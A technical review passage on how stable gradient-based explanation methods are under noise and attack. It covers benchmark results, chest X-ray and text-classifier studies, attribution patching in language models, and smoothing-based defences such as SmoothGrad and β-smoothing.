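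The maximum covers a set of randomly perturbed inputs $x'$ that keep the original label. An input-relative value of 3 means that for at least one of them, a 1% change in the input changed the explanation by 3%. Lower values mean more stable explanations. Both papers report logarithms of these values, so the reported numbers can be negative. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a difference of 1 corresponds to a factor of about 2.7.

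OpenXAI tests logistic regression and small neural networks with two hidden layers on data about loans, income, bail decisions and health. A March 2024 revision used 1,000 test cases per dataset. Input-relative instability, averaged over both kinds of model, was 3.16 for the gradient and 3.37 for gradient × input. The gap was wider for output-relative instability, which averaged 2.91 for the gradient and 4.49 for gradient × input.

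The table separates the two kinds of model and adds results from the 2022 version, averaged over the five datasets on credit, income and bail.

| Version | Model | Relative to | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | logistic regression | input | 2.71 | 1.50 |
| 2022 | neural network | input | 4.12 | 1.90 |
| 2022 | neural network | output | 9.90 | 7.95 |
| 2024 | logistic regression | input | 1.78 | 2.10 |
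| 2024 | logistic regression | output | 1.04 | 3.56 |
| 2024 | neural network | input | 4.54 | 4.64 |
| 2024 | neural network | output | 4.78 | 5.43 |

In the 2022 version, gradient × input was more stable than the gradient alone. For neural networks, this held on all five datasets and both measures, and the average input-relative difference corresponds to a factor of about nine. In the 2024 revision, gradient × input was less stable in every row of results, but for neural networks the input-relative difference was only 0.10, or about 10%.

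The 2022 version used noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and also flipped 3% of the yes-or-no features. The revision used noise of about 0.00001, which is smaller than almost any real measurement error. Such tiny noise rarely pushes a ReLU network across a kink, where the gradient jumps, so the revision largely misses the main source of instability in the gradient itself. This could explain why the multiplier looks relatively worse in the revision, but not why gradient × input did so much better than the gradient alone in 2022.

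The 2022 version also has a synthetic dataset on which gradient × input did exceptionally well with logistic regression. Its input-relative instability was 0.40, while integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and SHAP each scored above 5. The data probably favoured gradient × input because they consist of clusters in which one feature has a value of 6 or more and the others are mostly close to zero. The large feature tends to dominate the product, and noise of 0.05 changes its value by less than 1%. The advantage mostly disappeared on real datasets, where no single feature is so large.

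### Why the output measure penalises the product

The largest gap between the two methods in the 2024 revision is in output-relative instability for logistic regression, where gradient × input was about twelve times as unstable as the gradient. Most of this gap probably comes from the measure, because some changes to an input leave both the output and the gradient fixed but still change gradient × input.

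At the input $(2, 1)$, the logistic regression $f(x) = \sigma(x_1 - x_2)$ has output 0.731, gradient $(0.197, -0.197)$ and gradient × input $(0.393, -0.197)$. Raising both features by 0.1 leaves the output and the gradient unchanged, but gradient × input becomes $(0.413, -0.216)$, a change of 6%. The ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the output is therefore infinite.

Random noise almost always changes the output at least slightly. But the measure takes the maximum over all perturbations, so its value tends to come from one that barely changed the output. With the 50 perturbations used in *Rethinking Stability*, the smallest change in output is typically only a few per cent of the average change. Dividing by such a small number makes the product look very unstable.

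The gradient of a logistic regression isn't affected by this because it depends on the input only through the same weighted sum as the output, so it stays the same whenever the output does. In a neural network, the gradient can change even when the output doesn't, so the plain gradient loses most of its advantage. This is why the gap in the 2024 revision shrinks from a factor of twelve to about two.

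This account doesn't fit all the data. The 2022 version gives output-relative results for logistic regression on four datasets. Gradient × input was clearly less stable on the two health datasets, slightly more stable on the bail dataset, and clearly more stable on one of the credit datasets.

The opposing contributions in the example did grow, so even a large gap isn't evidence that the product is wrong. The output-relative measure is based on the assumption that an explanation shouldn't change when the output doesn't. This is reasonable for sensitivity in a logistic regression, but not for contributions that can offset each other.

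Integrated gradients did better than either method in the 2024 revision, with average instability of 1.95 relative to the input and 1.86 relative to the output. However, OpenXAI computes it without the multiplier. The result supports averaging the gradient along a path, which lowered instability to about a third of the plain gradient's, but it doesn't show how stable integrated gradients is in its standard version, which includes the multiplier. Someone who picks the method from the benchmark's public leaderboard and runs it with a library's usual settings would be using a different method from the one that scored well.

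### What counts as the true explanation

OpenXAI also scores explanations against a "ground truth", and gradient × input does badly on this test. On HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity credit, the gradient's rank correlation with the ground truth was 1.00, while that of gradient × input was 0.39 in the 2022 version and 0.29 in the revision. On the German Credit dataset, the 2022 figure for gradient × input was 0.06.

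These tests use the logistic regression's coefficients as the ground truth. The model's gradient is proportional to those coefficients, so it necessarily ranks the features in the same order. Gradient × input can match that order only if multiplying by the applicant's values happens to preserve it.

Suppose missed payments have the largest coefficient in a credit model, and an applicant has never missed one. The benchmark counts an explanation as correct if it ranks missed payments first, even though they contributed nothing to her score relative to a baseline of zero. The coefficients are the same for every applicant, so a method that does perfectly on the benchmark gives everyone the same ranking, which describes the model but explains little about one person's result.

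The SHAP results support this reading. SHAP also measures contributions, and its rank correlation on HELOC in the 2022 version was 0.38, almost the same as for gradient × input. LIME, which estimates local slopes, scored 0.99. The test gives high faithfulness scores to measures of sensitivity but not to measures of contribution.

Another of the benchmark's scores, which doesn't need a ground truth, adds noise to the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the predicted probability changes. A larger change is better. For logistic regression on the Adult Income dataset in 2022, gradient × input scored 0.395, the gradient 0.297 and a random ranking 0.326. These scores are weak evidence for or against the multiplier until someone explains why SmoothGrad scored 0.485, since it orders the features of a logistic regression in the same way as the gradient and should get a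 similar score. The code may have ranked one of these two explanations by signed values and the other by absolute values.

### Why SmoothGrad came first and then near last

SmoothGrad produced the most stable explanations in *Rethinking Stability*. That test used three datasets, with 100 test cases each and 50 perturbations per case. On the representation and output measures, SmoothGrad beat the other methods by 12.7% on average. It came first in most of OpenXAI's stability tables in 2022 but ranked near the bottom in the 2024 revision.

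The size of the perturbation can explain the reversal. SmoothGrad draws new noisy copies of the input each time it runs, so two runs on the same input give slightly different explanations. This sampling error stays the same when the perturbation is smaller, but the measure divides it by the size of the perturbation, so the error raises the result more when the perturbation is small.

OpenXAI averages over 500 noisy copies. If the copies' gradients vary by about 10% around their mean, the average has an error of about 0.4%, and two separate averages differ by about 0.6%. The table shows the effect on the input-relative score if the features are around 1 in size.

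| Noise added in the test | Sampling error divided by change in input | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | −2.1 |
| 0.00001 | 630 | 6.4 |

The sampling error is negligible with the larger noise, but with the smaller noise it is enough on its own to give SmoothGrad a worse score than the plain gradient's 4.54 on neural networks. *Rethinking Stability* used noise of 0.05, as did the 2022 version of OpenXAI, so all three rankings are consistent with this explanation.

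The revision also reduced the noise that SmoothGrad itself uses, from a standard deviation of about 0.22 to 0.1. Less smoothing should bring SmoothGrad closer to the plain gradient but shouldn't make it much worse. *Rethinking Stability* used a lower value still, 0.05, and SmoothGrad came first there.

SmoothGrad's poor result in the revision therefore matters little in practice. A user would hardly notice a 0.6% difference between two heatmaps. Using the same 500 noise draws for the original and the perturbed input would cancel most of the sampling error in the test. The same correction would help LIME, which also draws new samples on each run.

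The 2022 results probably overstate SmoothGrad's advantage, though. On HELOC with logistic regression, SmoothGrad's input-relative instability was −3.72 against 2.12 for the gradient, a factor of about 350. The gradient of a logistic regression changes so gradually that averaging it over moderate noise should make little difference, so something else in the calculation must have contributed to the gap.

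### Disputes over how to measure stability

These reversals raise the question of what a stability test should compare. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked whether an explanation should be stable if the model is not. Their answer depends on what the explanation is for: one used for debugging should include background noise that the model relies on, while one used to learn about the objects themselves should leave that noise out and may need to be more stable than the model.

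Vascotto and colleagues object to the noise that most tests add. Changing each feature of a loan application independently can produce an applicant unlike any in the data, and the model's behaviour there may be erratic because its training data included no such cases. They propose perturbations that resemble real data, and a score between 0 and 1 that can be compared across datasets and models. These perturbations make sense for estimating how an explanation behaves in ordinary use. They are less suitable for sensor noise, which can produce unrealistic values, and they don't cover attackers, who have no reason to stay close to real data.

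Vascotto and colleagues exclude the plain gradient and gradient × input from their tests because they consider both methods known to be unstable. Their support for this is weak for gradient × input. They cite two works, the comparison by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, where instability affected all seven methods, and the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues, who didn't test gradient × input. Vascotto and colleagues do test DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LRP, which all multiply by the input. In a ReLU network, basic LRP nearly equals gradient × input, so the two can't differ much in stability.

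To test their objection that the usual measures partly reflect the network, Kiourti and colleagues trained a good and a bad classifier on each of three image collections. For the bad ones, they made only one or two passes through the training data. On CIFAR-10, for example, the good classifier reached 83.9% accuracy and the bad one 56.9%. A standard sensitivity measure ranked the explanation methods differently depending on the classifier. Integrated gradients ranked last in stability for the good CIFAR-10 classifier but fourth for the bad one.

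The paper's own measure compares only inputs with similar scores. A separate generator, trained on about 1,500 copies of an image, produces the comparison images. This measure ranked the methods in the same order for the good and bad classifiers in every collection.

A constant order of methods is reassuring only if the measure tracks stability. The proposed measure is a plain distance, which favours methods with small attributions, so the order could be constant partly because the methods keep the same differences in scale. The model also doesn't always treat the comparison images as very similar, because Kiourti and colleagues let the predicted class's score, before conversion to a probability, differ by up to 5. With only two classes, a change of 5 could lower the model's confidence from 99.9% to about 87%, and an explanation that adds up to the score would have to change too.

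Kiourti and colleagues also compared stability with fidelity. They measured fidelity by setting groups of pixels to a baseline value and checking whether the fall in the score matched the sum of those pixels' attributions. Integrated gradients and gradient × input were among the less stable methods but had high fidelity. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method and had the lowest fidelity. They ask whether there is a trade-off between stability and fidelity.

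Smoothing may reduce fidelity, but this fidelity test favours methods with an input multiplier, just as OpenXAI's coefficients favour methods without one. Replacing a pixel with its baseline value removes its contribution, which SmoothGrad isn't designed to measure, so SmoothGrad would probably score badly even if it measured the network's sensitivity perfectly. Isolating the effect of smoothing would require multiplying SmoothGrad by the input and running the test again.

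## Studies on medical images, text and language models

Studies of medical images mostly check whether the highlighted area contains the disease, and whether a second network trained on the same images highlights the same area. They rarely recompute an explanation after adding noise to the input, as the benchmarks in the last section do.

### Chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on classifiers for two public collections of chest X-rays. One collection has 10,675 images, with outlines around each pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and the other has 14,863, with boxes around areas of pneumonia. For each method, they measured how well high attributions picked out the marked pixels, on a scale where 1 is perfect. As a low bar for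 comparison, they used the same map for every patient, made by averaging the marked areas from the training and validation images.

The table shows the pneumothorax results.

| Method | Multiplies by the input? | Compared with the average map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | worse |
| SmoothGrad | no | worse |
| Integrated gradients | yes | worse |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | yes | worse |
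| Guided backpropagation | no | no clear difference |
| Grad-CAM | no, but by the activations of a late layer | no clear difference |
| Guided Grad-CAM | no, but by the activations of a late layer | no clear difference |
| XRAI | yes, through integrated gradients | better |

On pneumothorax, XRAI, which sums integrated gradients over whole image regions, scored 0.224, compared with 0.142 for the average map and 0.024 for smoothed integrated gradients. On pneumonia, XRAI again came first with 0.519, followed by the average map with 0.465, and smoothed integrated gradients came last with 0.160. Networks trained specifically to mark the disease beat every method, with 0.404 on pneumothorax and 0.596 on pneumonia.

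The best and worst methods both multiply by the input, so this step doesn't determine how well a method locates the disease. XRAI's advantage probably comes from combining pixels into regions, which removes much of the speckle.

A low score also doesn't prove that a map misrepresents the network. A classifier might recognise a pneumothorax by the chest drain used to treat it. A faithful map would then highlight the drain and score badly. But the map would still mislead a radiologist who used it to find the disease. Arun and colleagues sensibly recommend a network trained to locate disease for that purpose.

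Arun and colleagues also trained the same kind of classifier twice and compared the two sets of maps using structural similarity, where 1 means identical. XRAI scored 0.643 on pneumothorax and 0.836 on pneumonia, while SmoothGrad scored 0.176 and 0.270. They call this repeatability, but the test changes the network and adds no noise to the X-ray. Two equally accurate networks may rely on different cues, in which case their maps should differ. Low repeatability is still a practical problem, because a hospital that installs retrained software could see a different area highlighted on the same X-ray.

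The ranking of methods doesn't carry over to other medical data. *Signal or noise?*, a 2026 study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, also compared maps from networks trained on the same data with different random starting weights. SmoothGrad's maps agreed most, with a correlation of 0.82, and Guided Grad-CAM's agreed least, with 0.29. On the chest X-rays, SmoothGrad had been the least repeatable method and Guided Grad-CAM one of the most repeatable. The two studies measured agreement differently, which may explain part of the reversal. Multiplying by the input can't explain it, because neither method does that.

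### Changes of scanner and camera

There is little evidence on how scanner noise affects these explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, a 2026 review, found that most studies judge their maps by eye or by expert opinion, and that relatively few measure robustness. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is the second most common method in those studies, mainly for brain scans. *Deep learning for Alzheimer's disease*, another review, cites a comparison in which integrated gradients was more stable than both Grad-CAM and LRP. Integrated gradients and basic LRP both multiply by the input, so that step can't explain the difference. The review notes that LRP's results depend heavily on which propagation rules the user picks.

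Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI*, come closer to testing the effect of a different device. They trained a classifier mostly on dermoscopy images (magnified photographs of the skin) and tested it on smartphone photographs. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy averaged over the four diagnoses, fell from 74% to 55%. In a separate audit, they altered images, for example by blurring, compressing or brightening them, and checked how stable the explanations from integrated gradients and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, were. They treat these results as descriptive and don't use them to decide which patients to refer to a specialist.

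A change of camera can change many of the predictions and lower accuracy, so a clinic with new equipment needs to check the predictions before the explanations. A test can show whether an explanation is fragile only in cases where the prediction stays the same.

Outside medicine, *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) did add random noise to test explanations of a network that distinguishes AI-generated images from real ones. With noise of standard deviation 0.03 on 184 images, max-sensitivity was between 0.91 and 1.09 for integrated gradients and two versions of Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients, which has an input multiplier, was thus about as sensitive as the Grad-CAM versions, which have none.

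The paper concludes that the noise reorders the pixels almost arbitrarily, which is probably an overstatement. If the distances are relative to the norm of the original map, as in widely used software, a distance of 1 between two maps of equal norm means a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is a large change but leaves the maps partly similar. Some of the change could also be correct, because a detector of generated images may rely on faint traces that this much noise partly covers.

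### Word vectors as inputs

Nobody can multiply a gradient by a word. In a text classifier, gradient × input instead multiplies each number in the word's learned vector by its own derivative, and adds up the products to get one score per word:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d} x_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the $j$-th entry in the vector of word $i$, and $d$ is the number of entries in the vector (768 in BERT). Integrated gradients does the same with gradients averaged along a path from a baseline, usually all zeros, to the input.

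Multiplying the gradient by the input is harder to justify for text than for images. A pixel value of 0.4 means roughly half as much light as 0.8, so it makes sense to ask how much the light contributed. Halving the vector for "excellent" doesn't produce "fairly good", and a vector of zeros usually doesn't represent any word. The score estimates the effect of shrinking a word's vector to zero, which is a slightly odd way to measure what the word contributes to a sentence.

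Swapping a word for a synonym replaces its whole vector, as a typing error does. Suppose a word has the vector $(0.3, -0.2)$ and the gradient is $(2, 1)$, so its score is $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$. If its synonym has the vector $(0.2, -0.4)$ and the gradient stays the same, the new score is $0.4 - 0.4 = 0$, so the change in the word vector alone removes the whole attribution. In a linear model the output would also fall by 0.4, so an attacker trying to keep the output fixed would have to offset the drop with another word.

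Unswapped words keep their vectors, so the multiplier term from the earlier split is exactly zero for them, and any change in their attributions comes from the gradient. Researchers can therefore separate the two causes unusually cleanly in text by comparing only these words' attributions before and after the swap.

### Swapping words to change an explanation

*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that swaps words to change the explanation while keeping the predicted label. It needs only the model's outputs and explanations. The attack first masks each word in turn to find which one changes the explanation most. Starting with that word, it tries up to 15 replacements with similar meanings and the same part of speech, and picks the one that changes the explanation most without changing the label. It then moves on to the next word,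 until it has replaced a set share of the text.

The attack targeted six kinds of network on five collections of news articles and reviews. The explanations were integrated gradients, attention weights, and the plain gradient with the absolute values of its components summed for each word. For every model and method, the attack substantially lowered the correlation between the original and altered explanations, and did so much more than random synonyms did. No network was clearly more robust than the others under the plain gradient or integrated gradients, but the attention weights of transformers were somewhat more robust.

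So the plain gradient, which has no multiplier, is fragile on text as well. The experiment doesn't show how much the multiplier adds to this fragility, because the other method also averages over a path and keeps the signs of the components, which the plain gradient method doesn't do. Ivankay and colleagues also compare attributions over the whole text, including the replaced words, so their correlations don't separate the two causes.

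One example is a news item about Romania's wish to host an American military base. After three words were replaced, the correlation between the integrated-gradients explanations before and after was −0.07, while the model's confidence in the label "World" only fell from 0.99 to 0.97. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems that an explanation can change completely while the prediction stays the same. One replacement changed "rumsfeld" to "clinton", a different person. The fall in confidence also lowers the log-odds, the score before conversion to a probability, from about 4.6 to 3.5. If the attributions explain that score, their total must be about a quarter smaller.

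Ivankay and colleagues also compiled fixed lists of common swaps, which an attacker can apply without querying the model. Some of these are just as doubtful, since a reader would notice "oil" replaced with "tar" or "movie" with "cinematographic". *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers (2022)* addresses this by dividing the change in the explanation by how perceptible the edit is, so an explanation does worst if it changes greatly after an edit that hardly anyone would notice.

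The fixed lists still lowered the correlations, and so did texts altered to attack one model and then given to another. In some cases, these transferred attacks lowered the average correlation by about 0.4 more than random synonyms did, with around a tenth of the words replaced. For text, an attack built on a substitute model can therefore work against the original, though less well than a direct attack. Ivankay and colleagues ran all these tests in a laboratory, on classifiers they had trained themselves, so the results show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone tries.

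*Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022) reports that integrated gradients changed substantially after misspellings as well as after synonym swaps. Misspellings are closer to ordinary noise, so a company that explains decisions about customers' emails should expect some instability even without an attack.

### The same product inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers in this field also use gradient-times-input, but apply it to activations inside the network.

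Activation patching directly measures how much one part of a language model affects its prediction. For example, a model might read "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" and predict "Mary". A researcher runs the model on a second prompt with one name changed, copies one part's activation from that run into the run on the original prompt, and measures how far the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" shifts. Each part needs its own run. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

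Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If a part has activation $a$ on the first prompt and $a'$ on the second, and $M$ is the measured preference, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a)\cdot\nabla_a M(a)$$

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) call a version of this formula for the connections between a model's parts "essentially identical" to gradient × input with a baseline. The baseline is more sensible than a vector of zeros because it comes from a real prompt.

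Attribution patching also has a true answer to aim at, which makes it possible to find out which factor is at fault. By the same argument that gives integrated gradients its completeness, the exact effect of replacing one activation is

$$\Delta = (a' - a)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_a M\big(a + t(a'-a)\big)\,dt$$

The factor $a' - a$ is the same in both formulas, and the researcher knows it exactly, so the whole error comes from using the gradient at one point instead of its average along the path. Leaving out this factor wouldn't reduce the error, and the result would no longer estimate the effect of replacing $a$ with $a'$.

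### Where the estimate fails

Kramár and colleagues identify two ways in which attribution patching misses important parts of a model. One occurs in attention, which sets how much weight each earlier token gets. If only one token's score $z$ changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is almost flat at both ends. Suppose the score is 6 on the first prompt and −1 on the second. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.269, a drop of 0.73. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.017, about 42 times too small. Their correction recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all the attention scores takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

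The other failure is cancellation, which can occur when a part of the model raises the output directly but lowers it through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10% gives −0.99 and a total of 0.01, which makes the part look ten times less important. To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values. This requires one backward pass per layer.

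More generally, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to curvature. With $\delta = a' - a$, the leading term of the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $M$ with respect to the activation. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature comes mainly from the layers after the patched part. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the part's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting only for the activation function's curvature made the estimates far worse, with errors above 750%.

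### Correcting the gradient factor

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of the gradient factor. Its method, relevance patching, keeps the activation difference and replaces only the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For the network's smooth activation functions, it uses $\sigma(z)/z$ instead of the slope $\sigma'(z)$, as basic LRP does. The paper compares the gradient-based and LRP-based estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts about who received an object.

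The table gives the correlation with the true effects, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching. These models have two kinds of layer, attention and feed-forward, and each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream.

| Model | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
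| GPT-2 Large | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

Changing only the gradient factor turned a useless estimate into a very good one for the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large. The same change made estimates slightly worse for attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, and the correlations remained mediocre in Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested.

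Hanna and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over five blends of the two prompts' word vectors. They used the scores to pick out circuits, small sets of connections that should reproduce the model's behaviour when activations from the second prompt replace everything else. On six tasks with GPT-2 Small, the averaged version found circuits at least as faithful as those from plain attribution patching. The gap was large on subject–verb agreement, because the plain version selected 100 or 200 connections that didn't form a circuit. But on the task about names, circuits from both versions recovered only about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits chosen using activation patching scores recovered more than 80%.

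Averaging the gradients did not consistently reduce the error of individual scores. This makes sense because blending the prompts changes every part of the network at once, while patching changes only one part, so the averaged gradient differs slightly from the one in the exact formula.

Zhang and Wang apply integrated gradients to one part at a time, which matches the formula, and compare it with their own correction. This correction adds the curvature term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, either once or in five smaller steps along the path. The figures below are the average errors for the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of the true effects.

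| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too slow |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | too slow |

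The correction works well for names in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia, the activations differ so much between the prompts that a single step overshoots and doubles the error. For facts, every method leaves errors of 40% or more, which is hard to attribute to curvature. Integrated gradients and the stepwise correction should both approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, yet on Gemma both have an error of about 40.6%. Either the output changes within a part of the path so narrow that both methods skip it, or the estimated and measured effects differ in a way that more steps won't fix.

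Another option is to measure some effects exactly and use the errors to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They patch a small representative sample of parts, take the median error, and add it to all the estimates they didn't check. They use the remaining computing time to patch the parts with the largest estimates. On Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates.

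Zhang and colleagues also learned a correction for each part's average effect from earlier prompts. This cut the error by 75% to 79% on factual questions, but raised it by 52% on the names task with Qwen2.5 7B. They think the error rose because the measurements over-represented prompts where a part's estimate was already large, which gave a biased picture of its typical error.

### Approximation error and sensitivity to the prompt

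These errors are different from fragility under noisy inputs, although curvature contributes to both. Attribution patching can be wrong by a factor of 42 and still return the same number every time. Correcting the estimate fixes that error, but even an exact measurement can change when somebody rewords the prompt, because the model may really use its parts differently.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) studies the second problem for the version that averages gradients. According to Zhang and Wang's summary, this version's results are unstable when the prompts or the method's settings vary. Researchers who find a circuit with one set of prompts should therefore repeat the search with reworded prompts, even if activation patching has confirmed every score.

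## Alternative explanation methods

Users who find gradient-times-input maps too unstable can change the explanation method without changing the model. The smallest change is to drop the multiplication by the input. The map then no longer depends on which colour the data format stores as zero, but it loses completeness and can no longer be read as showing each input's contribution. The gradient's own instability remains, so this change usually does little about noise. For example, in the earlier model with a kink, $f(a,b) = \max(3a+b,\; a+3b)$, the plain gradient still switches from $(3, 1)$ to $(1, 3)$ between the inputs $(1.01, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1.01)$.

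### Averaging the gradient over noise

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. With normally distributed noise $\varepsilon$ of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each feature, and infinitely many copies, it returns

$$s(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* gives a stability guarantee for this average. If the gradient is never longer than $G$, then $s$ changes at most $G/(2\sigma)$ times as fast as the input. This is because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs fall mostly in the same region, so the two averages contain mostly the same gradients. Wider noise increases this overlap and lowers the limit.

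The constant in this guarantee is a little too small. For $f(x) = |x|$, the slope is always −1 or 1, so $G = 1$. Near zero, SmoothGrad changes $0.8/\sigma$ times as fast as the input, which is above the stated limit of $0.5/\sigma$. Replacing the ½ with $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.8, gives a limit that holds for every model whose gradient is no longer than $G$. The practical conclusion stays the same. In the kink example with $\sigma = 0.1$, the corrected limit is 25. Between the two points, SmoothGrad changes 11 times as fast as the input, and the plain gradient changes 100 times as fast.

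Much of the guarantee survives multiplication by the input. Splitting the change into a gradient term and a multiplier term, as before, gives

$$\|(x+\delta)\odot s(x+\delta) - x\odot s(x)\| \;\le\; \Big(\max_i|x_i|\cdot\frac{G}{2\sigma} + G\Big)\,\|\delta\|$$

For pixels between 0 and 1 and $\sigma = 0.1$, the bracket is $5G + G$, or $8G + G$ with the corrected constant, so the multiplier raises the limit by a fifth or an eighth, respectively. However, no single limit now covers all inputs, because the first part grows with the largest feature value. Adding more noise shrinks only the first part. In a linear model, SmoothGrad returns the ordinary gradient, so the top two features of the earlier linear example would swap exactly as they did without smoothing.

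The order of averaging and multiplying also matters slightly. The user can multiply the averaged gradient by the original input, or average the gradient × input maps of the noisy copies. The second method adds $\sigma^2\,\partial s_i/\partial x_i$ to the attribution of feature $i$, which in the kink example is only about 0.06 on attributions of roughly 2.

Real implementations typically use 10 to 50 copies. The number needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of $G$ but only with the logarithm of the number of features, and the experiments needed far fewer copies than the theory requires. Each copy takes one gradient computation.

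SmoothGrad's main drawback is that it explains a blurred version of the model. Suppose $f(a,b) = a + 0.1\sin(50b)$ and $b = 0$. The gradient is $(1, 5)$, so $b$ looks five times as important as $a$, although the sine term never changes the output by more than 0.1. With a noise standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.02$, SmoothGrad gives $(1, 3.0)$. With $\sigma = 0.05$, it gives $(1, 0.2)$, so $a$ looks more important. The wider noise probably suits someone who wants to know what drives the score, but an engineer looking for weaknesses needs to see the effect of the sine term, because an attacker could exploit it.

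Nothing in the method determines which $\sigma$ is right, yet a pixel that seems unimportant at one noise level can become important at another. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves this for a variant that averages squared gradients. Sarpong and Commey point out that taking absolute values before averaging gives a result that is not the gradient of any smoothed model, so the user can't state which model it describes. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) adds, citing earlier work, that the noisy copies may lie outside the data the model learned from.

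Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) treat this kind of loss more generally in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They use the term "explanation gap" for the distortion that results when a method smooths an explanation by replacing the network with a surrogate, and they measure this gap for several methods.

### Softening the network for the explanation

Dombrowski and colleagues get a similar effect from a single forward and backward pass. Their β-smoothing replaces every ReLU with a softplus, the smooth function from their curvature theorem, when computing the explanation but not when making predictions. A smaller $\beta$ tightens the theorem's limit, and they found a value around 1 works well.

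"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" proves that, for a single unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$, β-smoothing (replacing ReLU with softplus) is equivalent to SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies of the input and noise from a particular bell-shaped distribution. The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks, though the two methods' maps look alike there.

An attacker who doesn't know about the smoothing gains little. When Dombrowski and colleagues lowered $\beta$ on images altered to fool the ordinary explanation, the original map came back. They also tested attackers who know about the smoothing and target the smoothed explanation directly, running 100 targeted attacks on the gradient and on LRP, each in its ordinary, SmoothGrad and β-smoothed form. Most of the smoothed maps ended up less similar to the attacker's target than the ordinary maps did, even though the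 attacks altered the images at least as much. In a second comparison, β-smoothing made all six explanation methods they tested harder to manipulate, including gradient × input.

This is good evidence that smoothing helps, but it doesn't establish how much. Dombrowski and colleagues plot the results without giving summary numbers. They also limited the attack to 500 steps for five of the six β-smoothed methods, but allowed 1,500 for five of the six ordinary methods. Attacking a smoother function may take fewer steps, but a longer attack might have narrowed the gap between the smoothed and ordinary methods.

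The drawback is again that the explanation describes a different network. In the kink example with $\beta = 1$, gradient × input becomes $(2.04, 1.96)$, a sensible division. But these attributions add up to 4.00, while the softened network's output is 4.69 and the real model's is 4.02. In a deep network, such discrepancies could build up from layer to layer. Dombrowski and colleagues also observed that gradient maps look more like guided backpropagation maps as $\beta$ falls. That is slightly worrying, because guided backpropagation maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights.

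### Certified explanations

With either kind of smoothing, a user still can't tell which parts of a particular map would survive an attack. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, provide a guarantee for individual pixels. It works with any attribution method:

1. Compute the map and rank the pixels. Label the top $K$% "important" and the rest "unimportant".
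2. Add normally distributed noise to the image, and repeat the first step on 100 noisy copies.
3. For each pixel, count how many copies give it each label.
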